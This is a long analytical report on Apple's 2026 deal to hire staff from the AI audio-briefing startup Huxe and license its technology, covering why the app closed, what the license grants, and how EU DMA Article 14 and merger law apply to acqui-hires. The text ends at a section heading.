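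The promise covered only Huxe's own systems, but the app had also sent some information to the AI companies whose models it used. How long those companies kept it depended on their own rules. The notice did not remind people to disconnect their email and calendar accounts. Former users can check the settings of those accounts and remove any access Huxe still has, which is sensible even if the company deleted everything it held.

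### Competition from larger companies

Soon after the announcement, the startup newsletter Failory blamed Huxe's closure on competition. In *Turned Into A Feature*, Nico argued that a personal audio briefing fits naturally inside products people already use. Huxe had to persuade people to download a new app, while Google, Amazon and Spotify could add a similar feature to their existing apps.

Most of the competing products did not do what Huxe's daily briefing did, which weakens this argument. The timing does fit it, since Amazon and Spotify both announced AI-generated podcasts in the week Huxe closed.

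Google launched Audio Overviews in 2024, and Neowin's *Amazon Alexa+ can now generate podcasts in minutes using AI* compared Amazon's new feature with them. But to get a briefing on her day with Audio Overviews, Nadia would have had to gather the source material herself every morning. Nico also counts Daily Listen, another Google audio product, among Huxe's rivals. Google was probably the most dangerous competitor in the long run, since it already ran the email and calendar services that many users had to connect to Huxe.

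Amazon began offering Alexa Podcasts in the United States on May 18, three days before Huxe's notice. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s new Alexa feature generates entire podcast episodes using AI*, two AI hosts discuss any topic the user chooses, and Amazon has licensing deals with more than 200 news organizations, including AP and Reuters. The feature is part of Alexa+, which is included with Prime and costs $19.99 a month without it. Alexa first outlines the episode so the user can change its length or direction before any audio is generated, according to PPC Land's *Alexa now generates podcast episodes on any topic on demand* (2026).

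Amazon's podcast feature was very close to DeepCast, the Huxe feature that answered a single question, and a startup with $4.6 million could hardly have matched Amazon's news licenses. The Amazon feature was much less like Huxe's daily briefing. PhilSTAR Life's *Alexa+ can now produce AI-generated podcasts* (2026) reported on May 19 that Amazon was still exploring news briefings and recordings based on personal documents. Nadia could have asked for an episode about the history of Denver, but the feature would not have reminded her of her flight there the next day.

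Spotify came closest to Huxe, in stages. On May 7 it began letting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, save audio they generated to the user's library. PPC Land's *Spotify lets AI agents save personal podcasts directly to your library* gives a daily digest and a weekend schedule as examples. People could already get a kind of personal briefing this way, but only if they used agents such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, which are mainly programmers' tools.

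Two weeks later, Spotify announced Personal Podcasts, which needed no outside agent. According to Android Authority, the user types a prompt, chooses a voice and decides how often the program should update. The feature could produce a daily briefing based on the listener's location and interests, so Nadia could have heard the weather and some film news, but not her sister's email.

Another Spotify product, Studio by Spotify Labs, offers to turn a user's "calendar, inbox, and more" into audio every morning, according to its product page. Huxe promoted itself on almost exactly the same feature. Spotify says in its announcement that Studio can also save the audio to the library where people already keep their music and podcasts.

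Huxe probably closed on the same day that Spotify presented its podcast features, not one day later, as Scott writes. Tubefilter's *Spotify is doing creator memberships, and also AI-generated podcasts* (2026), which covers the investor event where Spotify made the announcement, is dated May 21. Engadget's *Spotify is adding more AI gunk for podcasts and audiobooks* places the event on a Thursday, which May 21 was. Engadget also reports that American subscribers would get Personal Podcasts "soon," so they could not yet have left Huxe for that feature.

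Spotify's announcement therefore almost certainly did not prompt the closure. The founders had to make the decision, write the notice and plan the deletion of Huxe's data, and they are very unlikely to have done all this in a few hours. Amazon's launch three days earlier is only slightly more likely to have been the cause. The founders could have seen the competition coming, because Spotify's May 7 feature was public and they knew from working at Google what a large company could do with generated audio. Competition gave them good reason to doubt Huxe's future, but it does not explain why they closed that week.

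### The cost of a free app

Huxe was paying for AI models and earning nothing from its listeners, but it may not have run out of money. If each of its five employees cost $300,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, they would have cost about $2.1 million from December 2024 to May 2026. That would have left almost $2.5 million of its $4.6 million in funding for AI models and everything else. The $300,000 figure is a guess, and the team may once have been larger, but the funding could plausibly have lasted beyond May.

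Growth would have been a bigger problem. If a daily briefing cost ten cents to produce, which is also an invented figure, ten thousand daily listeners would cost $365,000 a year. A hundred thousand would cost $3.65 million, more than Huxe would have had left in this example. Huxe had to write and voice a new program for each person every morning, while an ordinary podcast can reach many more people at little extra cost because they all hear the same recording. Falling model prices would have helped, but a popular free app could still have used up the money faster than an unpopular one.

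Larger companies also seem to have worried about these costs. Spotify planned to offer Personal Podcasts to Premium subscribers and limits usage of Studio, while Amazon includes Alexa Podcasts in a paid service. Both companies can use generated audio to help keep existing subscribers. Huxe would have had to convince people to pay for the audio alone, while Prime members were getting something similar at no extra charge.

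Huxe could have put off charging by raising more money, but investors would have wanted to see a growing audience that kept coming back. Nico suggests several reasons why Huxe may not have had one. Many people hesitate to give a new startup access to their inbox. Those who do must also trust the app not to miss anything important. If Huxe left out her sister's message even once, Nadia might start checking her inbox after every briefing, and the briefing would no longer save her time. Nico also argues that people are less forgiving of bad audio than of bad writing, because they can skim text but have to sit through a robotic sentence.

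IoT For All's reviewer had independently found the email summaries inconsistent, which partly supports the complaint about reliability. But unreliable summaries and robotic voices would also cause trouble for Spotify and Amazon. A large company can keep a feature that few people use, while Huxe had no other product to sell.

Nico's account also assumes, in a section on "reasons for failure", that the product had failed. That was hard to avoid in May, when nobody outside the companies knew of Apple's involvement. The account gives no figures for how many people used Huxe or stopped using it. The public signs of popularity were modest, including the 269 App Store ratings, but Huxe has not published its spending or said whether it tried to raise more money. The economic explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

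### Did Apple's offer come first?

The argument that Apple was involved is based on the nineteen days between Huxe's notice and June 9. Scott infers from this short gap that the two companies were well into discussions before Huxe wound down. The inference would be stronger if they had settled their terms some days before Apple filed, since the gap would then be even shorter.

This is a reasonable inference. Apple had to decide which employees it wanted, and lawyers had to agree on what the license covered. A company of Apple's size would have had to move quickly to finish in under three weeks, but it could have done so. Huxe had only five employees, and Apple was not buying the company, so it had less reason to examine Huxe's debts and contracts. Someone at Apple could have read the notice on May 21 and called Martin the next morning.

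Even if the talks began earlier, Apple's offer may not have caused the closure. It would have done so if Huxe was doing well in April when Apple offered its staff jobs, and the founders accepted and closed the app because they would no longer have time to run it. But the founders could instead have decided to close because Huxe was struggling, then asked several large companies whether they wanted the team and the technology, and Apple said yes. In either case, Huxe could have posted its notice on May 21 and Apple could have filed on June 9, so the dates don't show whether the offer ended the app.

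Neither company has disclosed who contacted whom or when, and these cases can't be told apart without that information. The companies also haven't disclosed whether Huxe had looked for new investors or talked to other possible buyers, which would help.

The remaining clues are weak. "The team is moving on to new things" could mean the team members already had jobs waiting at the same company, but founders often write something like this when they have no firm plans. Vránová, citing AppleInsider, reports that none of the five employees had listed a move on LinkedIn by October. That is only slight evidence against the idea that they closed Huxe to start at Apple right away, because people often update their profiles late and some may prefer not to advertise a new job at Apple.

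Apple and Huxe were probably already talking when the notice went up. The influence of an offer on the founders would have depended on their alternatives, which were not very attractive in May 2026. To keep Huxe going, they would eventually have needed more money for a free app in a market that Amazon and Spotify were just entering.

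## What does the agreement give Apple?

According to Vránová's account of the EU entry, Apple gets the right to offer jobs to certain Huxe AI employees and a non-exclusive license to the company's intellectual property. The contract must be longer than that, since the European Commission's guidance on the DMA says it publishes only a non-confidential summary of what a gatekeeper submits. The law also requires the gatekeeper to tell the Commission the deal's value or an estimate of it, so officials there probably know roughly what Apple paid, though the public does not.

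### The right to make job offers

Employers don't normally need permission to offer someone a job, so it may seem odd that Apple needed a right to do so. Apple could have written to Martin on the day the app closed.

The contract likely includes a right to make offers for several reasons, though neither company has confirmed any of them. Companies discussing a deal usually sign a confidentiality agreement first, and it often includes a promise not to recruit the other side's staff. A right to make offers would release Apple from any such promise. It would also give Apple some protection from Huxe's investors, who might otherwise complain that Apple had hired away the staff of a company they had funded. The founders also had reason to want it, since people who run a company owe it certain duties, and leaving together for Apple is safer with the company's consent.

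Reporters differ on how firm this part of the deal is. Rechsteiner, Vránová and Bergmann describe it as a right, which would let Apple interview the whole team and hire nobody. But Küstür (2026) writes in *Apple, Huxe'un yapay zekâ teknolojisini lisanslıyor* that Apple *will* make the offers, and Scott writes that the deal "involves making employment offers."

The weaker version is more likely to be correct. Rechsteiner and Vránová seem to follow the official entry more closely than Küstür and Scott, who both relay MacRumors. Apple has also used firmer language before. In 2025 it told the Commission that it would "hire certain North American-based employees" of Pointable, according to the notice as quoted by Comte. Still, Apple very likely intended to make some offers when it negotiated this agreement.

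The employees can refuse in any case, and it is unclear whether only Apple had permission to recruit them. If other companies did too, Google could have offered Martin her old job back.

In a contract, "certain employees" often means the people on an attached list. That list could name only the three founders, only the engineers, or everyone.

Even the size of the team is uncertain. The figure of five comes from Huxe's LinkedIn profile, which AppleInsider cited in October, more than four months after the app stopped working. People update their own LinkedIn profiles, so the count could include someone who had already left or omit someone who never had a profile. It is good evidence that Huxe was tiny, but it can't reliably show exactly who worked there in June.

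Outsiders can sometimes work out whom Apple is hiring. In October 2025, Apple notified the Commission that it would take on the only employee of invrs.io, a small company that worked on AI-guided optical design. With only one person to look for on LinkedIn, MacRumors concluded in *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026) that it was apparently the founder, Martin Schubert. Identifying the hires is much harder with Huxe, because Apple may have wanted any combination of a product manager, a designer, an engineer and their colleagues.

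### Has anyone moved to Apple?

Scott and Küstür both noted in October that the filing does not show whether anyone accepted an offer, and none of the five people on LinkedIn had listed a new job by then. On November 4, almost five months after Apple's filing, Bergmann still had no information about who was moving.

At least some of the team probably accepted the job offers. Martin was Huxe's chief executive, so she presumably approved the agreement, and she would have known whether she and her two co-founders wanted to work at Apple. It would have been strange for the companies to arrange offers they expected the staff to turn down. But some of the staff may have changed their minds once they saw the salary, job title or team.

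Neither company has clarified the matter. Küstür first writes that Apple announced the agreement, but then traces the news to the Commission filing and adds that Apple has not explained which products might use the technology. Scott also reports no public statement from Apple about its plans. For Huxe's side, both articles rely on the farewell notice from May.

### What the license covers

The reports don't specify which kinds of Huxe's intellectual property Apple may use. Copyright protects the code and probably some of the longer written instructions that Huxe gave its language models. A patent would protect an invention, a trademark protects the company's name, and trade-secret law protects useful knowledge it keeps confidential. Apple presumably wanted the code and the knowledge much more than the name.

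Huxe's software selected her sister's message over the shoe ad for Nadia's morning briefing and stored her preferences. Huxe could license that software, assuming it owned the code. It could not license the language models that wrote the script or the voices that read it, because those belonged to other companies. It also could not license the software its founders had written at Google, which belongs to Google.

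Apple therefore gets mostly the software that handled the steps between the user's inbox and the finished voice. Reviewers had given more praise to a different part of the product.

The deal may not include any patents. When Apple made a similar agreement with the avatar startup Animato, it also acquired the startup's pending patent applications, according to IIPLA, an intellectual property law association. None of the reports on Huxe mention any. This is only weak evidence, because the US patent office usually publishes applications 18 months after filing, so anything Huxe filed after early June 2025 could still have been secret in early December 2026.

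Apple could also have a license to use Huxe's code without having a copy of it. Its engineers could then lawfully build software that worked like Huxe's, but they would have to write it themselves. Apple very probably asked for the code too, though the reports mention only the rights.

### What Huxe keeps

Because the license is non-exclusive, Huxe could still reopen the app, license the software to another company or sell it. If a competitor copied something Huxe had patented, normally only Huxe could sue, because companies with non-exclusive licenses generally cannot.

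The license may still be quite secure. Under American law, someone who buys a patent or software generally has to honor a written license from the previous owner. If Huxe's investors sold everything to Amazon, for example, Apple could probably keep using the technology it licensed.

How much Apple can do with the license depends on terms that are not public. A full agreement would normally settle these points:

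| Term | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| Price | It would help show whether Huxe's investors recovered any of their $4.6 million. |
| Length | Apple could build the software into its products for good under a permanent license. Under a three-year license, it might have to pay again or remove it. |
| Field of use | A license limited to podcasts would not let Apple use the software in Siri. |
| Changes | Apple would want to adapt the code to its own models and own the improvements. |
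| Source code | Apple's engineers would need the readable version of the code, and preferably the notes that explain it. |
| Sublicensing | Apple would need this right before it could let outside app developers build on the software. |

Apple probably got generous terms, though this is a guess based on the two companies' bargaining positions. Huxe had already shut down its only product, so its owners had little to lose by granting a permanent license for any purpose, and Apple had no obvious reason to accept less.

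How Apple divided its money would matter as much as the total. A license fee would go to Huxe, which would pay its bills and could then return what was left to its investors. Salaries and signing bonuses would go directly to the people Apple hired. In a hypothetical $10 million deal, the investors could have done well if $9 million was the license fee, but they could have lost most of their money while the founders did well if $9 million was bonuses.

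### What happened on June 9?

Apple almost certainly informed the Commission on June 9, as most reports say. Bergmann gave that as the date of the agreement, which is not necessarily right. The invrs.io case also supports June 9 as the notification date, because the Commission published that notice in February 2026 after what MacRumors calls a four-month waiting period, and Huxe's entry appeared four months after June 9.

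Bergmann could still be right by coincidence. Article 14 of the DMA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)* reproduces, requires a gatekeeper to inform the Commission after concluding an agreement but before carrying it out. If Apple followed that order, it had signed by June 9, possibly that same morning. It could also have signed weeks earlier, even before Huxe told its users about the closure on May 21, because the article sets no deadline in days for giving notice after signing.

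The same rule helps date the staff's move to Apple. If Apple complied, nobody should have started work there under this agreement before June 9, twelve days after Huxe ended the service. Article 14 covers only "concentrations," and it is debatable whether a hiring and licensing deal is one, but Apple reported this deal as though the article applied.

### Did Apple acquire Huxe?

AppleInsider gave its article a second headline, *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (2026). Rechsteiner's subheading nearly contradicts this, describing the deal as "talent and license instead of takeover" (translated). Levytam agrees with Rechsteiner that it was not an outright acquisition. Küstür's headline describes Apple as taking in Huxe's technology, but the article explains that there was no direct purchase.

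Reports on these deals use "acquisition" loosely. MacRumors describes Apple as "acquiring" the sole employee of invrs.io, and Comte writes of the acquisition of staff at Pointable. Nobody can own an employee, so in these cases the word means little more than hiring someone by arrangement with their old employer.

Huxe probably still owns its technology. A more serious argument to the contrary is AppleInsider's warning that the license may be mere legal semantics, but Apple's other filings count against it. Apple told the Commission that it would acquire certain assets from Pointable, and it reported acquiring Animato's patent applications separately from the license to Animato's other technology. Apple evidently tells the Commission when it is taking ownership of something, so "non-exclusive license" probably has its normal meaning here.

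It is unclear whether that ownership is worth much. Suppose all five employees have gone to Apple. In early 2027, a car maker that wants spoken briefings in its dashboards asks Huxe's remaining owners for the same license Apple has, and they agree.

The car maker would get permission to use the software and possibly a copy of the code as it stood in May 2026. It would get no users and, assuming Huxe deleted its user data as promised, no listening histories to show which briefings people had finished and which they had turned off. It would still have to pay other companies for the language models and the voices. If a new model started putting shoe ads into the briefings, nobody would be left at Huxe to help. Martin's team could move the product to a different model in about a day because they had written the code, but a newcomer might need weeks just to find out how it ranked the emails.

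The car maker might well decide to build its own version. Huxe released an app to invited users about six months after its founding, and it spent part of that time on a business chatbot and other ideas that it dropped. A capable team that had already seen the finished app might not need any longer. This limits what a third party would sensibly pay for a license once Huxe's team has left. The code could still save some work, especially if it came with a record of what Huxe had tried and abandoned, and a license would be worth more if Huxe had a patent that was hard to avoid.

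If everyone moved to Apple, AppleInsider is close to right about the practical result. Apple would have the people and could use their work, while Huxe's owners would keep software that few others wanted.

Even then, Huxe would remain responsible for its promises to users. If Nadia discovered next year that Huxe had never deleted her data, her complaint would be against Huxe, and Apple could reasonably say that it had never owned the company.

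The result would be quite different if only some of the team moved. If Martin had turned Apple down, for example, she could reopen the app or help the car maker install and maintain the software, and the license would be worth far more to outsiders. If nobody accepted, Apple, much like the car maker, would have the right to use code from a closed app but nobody to explain it. Whether AppleInsider's description is accurate depends on how many people took the job. Rechsteiner's is accurate either way, so there is good reason to prefer it while that number is unknown.

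## Why did the EU make the deal public, and does its form avoid merger review?

The Huxe deal became public because Apple is a gatekeeper under the DMA, and Article 14 requires gatekeepers to inform the European Commission even of deals far too small for ordinary merger law. Apple did not need anyone's approval. The deal's form probably did not spare Apple a merger review, because buying Huxe outright would have been unlikely to trigger one anywhere. The form matters much more when the startup is large, and competition authorities have been examining such cases since 2024.

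### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. On July 8, 2026, a month after the Huxe notice, Apple lost a challenge to parts of its designation, according to MLex's *Apple loses DMA appeal over designation at EU lower-court* (2026). The Commission had designated Apple in 2023 for three services: the App Store, the iPhone's operating system and the Safari browser (General Court, 2026). Winning would probably not have freed Apple from Article 14, because it did not contest Safari's designation and one designated service is enough to make a company a gatekeeper.

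The European Union (2022, Article 14) requires gatekeepers to report any intended "concentration" that involves digital services or the collection of data. A concentration is a lasting change in who controls a business or part of one, and it is hard to say whether the Huxe deal qualifies. The duty applies regardless of size, even if no merger authority in Europe could review the deal, so the same list can include a five-person startup with no revenue and a company worth billions.

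The gatekeeper's notice must describe the companies, what they do, their annual sales in the EU and worldwide, the EU countries the deal concerns, and the deal's value, nature and rationale. Apple therefore should have told the Commission why it wanted Huxe's people and technology, which most press coverage has been guessing at. The Commission's guidance says the public summary should also cover the rationale, but reporters who read the Huxe entry have reported only the deal's terms.

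The Commission publishes the list and passes the information to EU countries' competition authorities. They can use it to ask the Commission to examine a deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows such requests even when the companies' sales are too low for the Commission to review the deal automatically.

Article 14 only requires a gatekeeper to inform the Commission of a deal, which it does by emailing a form to a dedicated address. No waiting period follows, so Apple could have made its first job offer the same day it sent the Huxe notice. In an ordinary EU merger review, the companies notify the Commission, wait at least several weeks and may not complete the deal until it approves. An entry in the list therefore doesn't mean the Commission cleared the deal, and it may have formed no view on how the deal affects competition.

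The DMA gives the Commission one power to stop gatekeepers' deals. Under Article 18, it can ban a gatekeeper from certain concentrations for a limited period as a penalty for systematically breaking the DMA's main rules. This requires at least three non-compliance decisions within eight years. The Huxe deal has no connection with that power.

### Why the public waited four months

The dates of three of Apple's 2026 deals show much the same gap.

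| Startup | Notice to the Commission | First public reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animato | January 2026 | May 19, 2026 | About four months |
| Huxe | June 9, 2026 | October 9, 2026 | Four months to the day |
| Ascend.io | Probably June 30, 2026 | About October 30, 2026 | About four months |

The four-month minimum comes from the Commission's practice, not the text of the DMA, which tells the Commission to publish the list annually and respect companies' business secrets. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says it aims to add summaries throughout the year, but always at least four months after it receives a notice. Each year's additions make up the annual list. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the DMA published in April, confirms the four-month minimum and explains it by the need to protect business secrets.

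*Apple acquires Sean Knapp’s Ascend.io* (Evans, 2026) reported the Ascend.io deal on October 30. *Datenanalyse* (Bergmann, 2026) relays AppleInsider's report that the deal was done on June 30. June 30 is more likely the date of the notice, as with Huxe, because October 30 is exactly four months later. Bergmann also wrote on November 6 that the Commission had updated its list just under two weeks before. An update around October 24 would be too early under the Commission's rule, so "two weeks" was probably a loose estimate.

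MacRumors' *Apple Taps Virtual Avatar Firm Animato's Expertise and Intellectual Property* gives only the month of the Animato filing. If the Commission followed its rule, Apple must have filed by January 19.

Four months is a minimum, and the Commission could take longer. In these cases it seems to have published almost as soon as it could, which makes the list fairly predictable. Because of the wait, the list is always at least four months behind. In early December 2026, it would still be missing any deal that Apple had reported since early August.

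National authorities can learn of a deal before it appears on the public list, and they presumably knew about Huxe during the summer. A country normally has only 15 working days after learning of a deal to request a referral under Article 22, so a competitor that first read about Huxe in October and complained to its national authority would probably have been too late to prompt a request.

### How can hiring people be a concentration?

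Article 14 takes its definition of a concentration from Article 3 of the Merger Regulation, which requires one company to gain lasting control over all or part of another business. Companies usually do this by buying shares, but the regulation also covers control gained through assets, contracts or "any other means," so a deal can count even if nobody buys a company. The buyer must still end up with a business, and a few employees are not necessarily a business.

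Under a 2008 Commission notice, acquiring assets counts as a merger if they form a business with a market presence and sales that can be traced to it. A license without other assets counts only if it is exclusive in at least some territory and transfers the business's sales.

The same kind of deal may or may not be a concentration, as the imaginary birdsong startup Wren illustrates. If the phone maker hires one of Wren's five engineers, Wren carries on and there is no concentration. If it hires all five, licenses the method, and has Wren direct its thousands of paying subscribers to a new birdsong app on the phone, it gains Wren's staff, technology and customers without owning any shares. That is very likely a concentration, even though Wren still legally exists. The answer is open to dispute if the phone maker hires three engineers and the subscribers slowly leave because the app keeps crashing.

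If the Commission applied its 2008 notice strictly, it might well decide that Apple's deal with Huxe was not a concentration. Apple's license is non-exclusive, the free app had no sales to transfer, and the app had been closed for twelve days when Apple filed. But the closure alone should not decide the question, because a buyer could then avoid the rules by asking a startup to shut its app a week before signing. An authority would have good reason to look at Huxe as it was before the closure, and to ask how much of the team Apple expected to get.

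Apple may have reported the deal as a precaution. In its April review, the European Commission says gatekeepers have reported several deals, including some acqui-hires, "on a cautionary basis" although they did not think the deals were concentrations. The Commission encourages this whenever there is doubt. It does not name the companies, but the Huxe deal is the kind it describes.

Apple also had a financial reason to be careful. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 1% of its worldwide annual sales for failing to report a deal under Article 14. Apple's annual sales exceed $400 billion, so the maximum fine would be over $4 billion, about a thousand times what Huxe raised from investors. A fine that large would be very unlikely for a deal this small, but filing a notice takes little effort. Apple's notice is therefore weak evidence that Apple considered the deal a concentration, and the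 Commission's publication of it is no stronger.

### The Microsoft and Inflection precedent

Microsoft's 2024 agreement with Inflection is the best guide to how authorities treat these deals. Inflection, an American startup, had built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, and took a non-exclusive license to its technology. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, including about $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection stayed independent and turned to selling AI to businesses.

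This deal was very similar in form to Apple's deal with Huxe. Three European authorities examined it, and all concluded that a deal of this kind could fall under merger law.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went furthest in examining Microsoft's deal with Inflection. Under British law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to cease to be distinct, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. The CMA decided that it had the power to review the deal because the team, its know-how and the license had given Microsoft most of Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. It cleared the deal on September 4, 2024, after a first-phase investigation, because Pi had few British users and Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much.

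The European Commission also considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a concentration, reasoning that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. But Inflection's sales were far too low for an automatic EU review, so the Commission relied on referrals from seven member states. It never assessed the effect on competition, because those countries withdrew their requests in September 2024 after a court ruling in a different case.

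Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded in November that it could not review the Inflection deal. German law covers some deals in which the startup has little revenue but the buyer pays more than €400 million, provided the startup has substantial operations in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt found that hiring nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a concentration, and that the price was high enough, but that Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

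These decisions make it difficult to argue that hiring and licensing always fall outside merger law. The authorities looked at what Microsoft actually gained, and making the license non-exclusive did not take the deal outside merger law. Only the CMA assessed whether the deal harmed competition. Rules about how large or how local a business must be prevented Germany and the EU from doing so, and the same rules would have applied to an ordinary purchase of Inflection.

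Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff when the authorities made their decisions, whereas in June Apple had only a right to make offers to people at Huxe. That difference could matter legally. The comparison with Inflection is weak if two people accepted, but fairly good, apart from the difference in size, if all five did.

### How Illumina limited the EU's options

The ruling that ended the EU's Inflection case concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail, which was developing blood tests for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe when Illumina agreed to buy it, so neither the Commission nor any EU country could normally have reviewed the purchase. France nevertheless referred the deal to the Commission, and several other countries joined the referral. The Commission accepted it and later prohibited the deal.

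The Commission did so under a policy, announced in 2021, of accepting referrals from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. *Which mergers should the European Commission review under the Digital Markets Act?* (2022), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, shows why it adopted that policy. Large digital platforms bought 1,149 companies between 1987 and July 2022, and the Commission reviewed 21 of those deals, less than 2%. Most of the rest escaped review because the company being bought had little or no revenue.

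Article 14 was supposed to make this policy work by having gatekeepers report small purchases to the Commission, which would then tell the member states. Any member state could refer a purchase back to the Commission for a proper review. Klein (2024), in *Merger remedies in the era of the Digital Markets Act (DMA)*, describes this as a way to keep a gatekeeper's purchase of a tiny startup from escaping scrutiny.

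On September 3, 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission cannot accept a merger referral from a country whose own law does not allow it to review the deal. The Commission dropped its 2021 policy of accepting such referrals, and Bruegel's statement that the Commission could review any gatekeeper's merger became out of date.

Some small deals can still be referred to the Commission. In Italy, Denmark and several other countries, the competition authority can "call in" some deals below the usual thresholds, which means it can require the companies to notify it of the deal if it sees a risk to competition. Italy did this with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup whose software manages AI chips, and referred the case to the Commission in 2024. The Commission approved the purchase that December, but Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

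Under Article 14, every EU country still learns about deals like Huxe, but after the Illumina ruling most of them can do little with the information. A country with call-in powers could in principle have reviewed the Huxe deal, but it would have had to decide that the deal was a concentration and that losing a free English-language app threatened competition at home, which would be hard to argue credibly.

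### What authorities have done since

The Commission's 2026 review contains the clearest recent EU statement on acqui-hires, which is mostly about making them visible. It advises gatekeepers to report acqui-hires in case of doubt. This makes the list of reported deals more complete but gives no one a new power to block them. By the end of 2025, gatekeepers had reported 55 intended concentrations, and the vast majority of those in 2025 focused on AI. The Commission says this information helped convince it that AI deserved attention in the review. It considers the reporting form fit for purpose and sees no need to change it at this stage.

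In the United States, a deal's legal form can affect whether companies must report it in advance. Companies must notify the government before completing many purchases of shares or assets worth more than a set amount, about $134 million in 2026. An exclusive patent license can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive license normally doesn't, and neither does hiring someone. A company can therefore spend billions on a carefully structured hiring and licensing deal without filing anything in advance.

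American authorities can still investigate such deals afterward. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reportedly looked into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in 2024. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's agreement with the chatbot company Character.AI, in which Google hired the company's founders and took a non-exclusive license. In December 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia hired the founder of the startup Groq and took a non-exclusive license to its technology in a larger deal, reportedly worth $20 billion. A few weeks later, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would look at whether companies were using acqui-hires to avoid merger review.

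In the UK, the CMA's Inflection decision gives it a broad basis for reviewing acqui-hires, but the duty to report deals is narrower. Since October 2025 Apple has had "strategic market status" there, which is similar to the EU's gatekeeper status and requires companies to report some acquisitions in advance. The duty applies only when they acquire a large enough stake in a company, for at least £25 million. Apple took no stake in Huxe, so it would not have had to report the deal under this rule even at a much higher price. Article 14 is better at revealing such deals, at least if gatekeepers keep reporting when they are unsure.

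### Do these deals dodge scrutiny?

The case against acqui-hires is strongest in the United States. A company that bought all of Inflection's shares for $650 million would have had to notify the government and wait, but it could hire nearly everyone and license the technology for the same money without doing either. If the two deals have much the same effect on competition, it makes little sense to review only the purchase, and companies have an obvious reason to choose the deal that avoids review.

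Hiring deals are also hard to reverse. A court can order a company to sell a factory or a subsidiary, but it can't realistically order 70 engineers to return to their former employer. If an investigation starts six months later, the old product may have closed and its users may have gone elsewhere. This is a good reason to make companies report large hiring deals before carrying them out.

It is less obvious what an authority should look for. Many critics worry about "killer acquisitions," in which a large company buys a possible competitor to shut it down. Bruegel gives the example of Beluga, a group-messaging service that Facebook bought in 2011. Within months, Beluga announced that it would close because it duplicated features of Facebook Messenger. Facebook may have wanted to remove a competitor or to use Beluga's ideas in its own product. Outsiders can't tell which from the closure,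 and Bruegel doubts that even internal documents would usually settle it.

Defenders of acqui-hires point out that many of the startups are in trouble anyway. If a small company runs out of money, its engineers leave one at a time, its investors get nothing and its code sits unused. A larger company that hires the whole team can continue the work, but a slow review could prevent that. Bruegel notes that companies may have to wait up to 40 days to learn whether the Commission will take a referred case, and must then suspend the deal while it investigates. A startup with two months of cash might not last that long. Employees also have a right to change jobs, and it would be strange for a competition authority to bar a designer who resigns from working for Apple.

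This defense is less convincing for the biggest deals. Nvidia was willing to pay $20 billion for a license and some of Groq's staff, so Groq was hardly a desperate startup. Employees who don't get an offer may also be worse off than in an ordinary purchase. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made AI coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Most of the staff stayed behind at a company that had lost its leaders. Cognition, a competitor, bought the rest of the company a few days later. This shows that a company can still be worth something after such a deal, but the employees could not have known at the time of Google's deal that anyone would buy it.

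A sensible rule would probably depend on the price and how much of the business moves, whatever the contract calls the deal. The authorities in the Inflection case were already taking a similar approach. However, most notification rules still use sales or share purchases to determine which deals authorities examine first.

### Did the form matter for Huxe?

The deal's form almost certainly did not help Apple avoid merger review, because buying Huxe outright would have been unlikely to trigger one. Even for a full purchase, an automatic EU review would have required at least two of the companies to have annual EU sales of more than €250 million each, or €100 million under an alternative test. Huxe had no sales. To reach the American threshold, Apple would have had to pay about 29 times the $4.6 million that Huxe had raised, and the German threshold is higher. The price is secret, but a closed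 app with modest ratings does not suggest one that high. The CMA has more flexible powers and might have been able to take the case, though it had little apparent reason to.

Bruegel proposed three signs that a gatekeeper's deal deserves a closer look: the two companies have the same users, the startup leads a market that will be critical, or the startup runs a core platform service under the DMA. Huxe would meet the first sign, since everyone who used it on an iPhone was also Apple's customer. But so would nearly any maker of iPhone apps, which suggests that this sign is too broad on its own. Huxe did not lead a market, since it competed with Google, Amazon and Spotify.

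Huxe comes closer to meeting the third sign than it first appears, because virtual assistants are among those core services and an app that reads your calendar aloud somewhat resembles one. Apple's 2010 purchase of Siri is a reason not to dismiss this. Siri was then an independent iPhone app with about 250,000 downloads. Bruegel treats the purchase as an example of a probably harmless deal, since Apple improved the app and gave it to all its users for free. But it also shows how little a startup's size can reveal about its technology's future. An authority reviewing Huxe today would have to guess what its technology will become, just as one reviewing the Siri purchase in 2010 would have had to.

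The argument about rescuing a failing company applies to Huxe only if it was failing before Apple made an offer. Even if it wasn't, and the deal made users lose an app they liked, the harm to competition was very small.

A better reason to care about the Huxe deal is that Apple makes many small deals. No authority would, or should, spend months reviewing a deal for five people and a free app. But a gatekeeper that makes a dozen such agreements could gather much of the talent in a new field without facing a review, because authorities generally assess deals one at a time under merger law. The Commission's list can't prevent this, but it lets outsiders compare the deals.

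## How does the deal compare with Apple's other AI deals of 2026?

At least eleven of Apple's deals with startups became public in 2026, and six of those startups, including Huxe, clearly worked on AI. The deals vary widely in size. Apple reportedly paid well over $1 billion for Q.ai, which had 100 employees, while two of the other startups were one-person companies.

### Was Huxe the fourth AI deal of the year?

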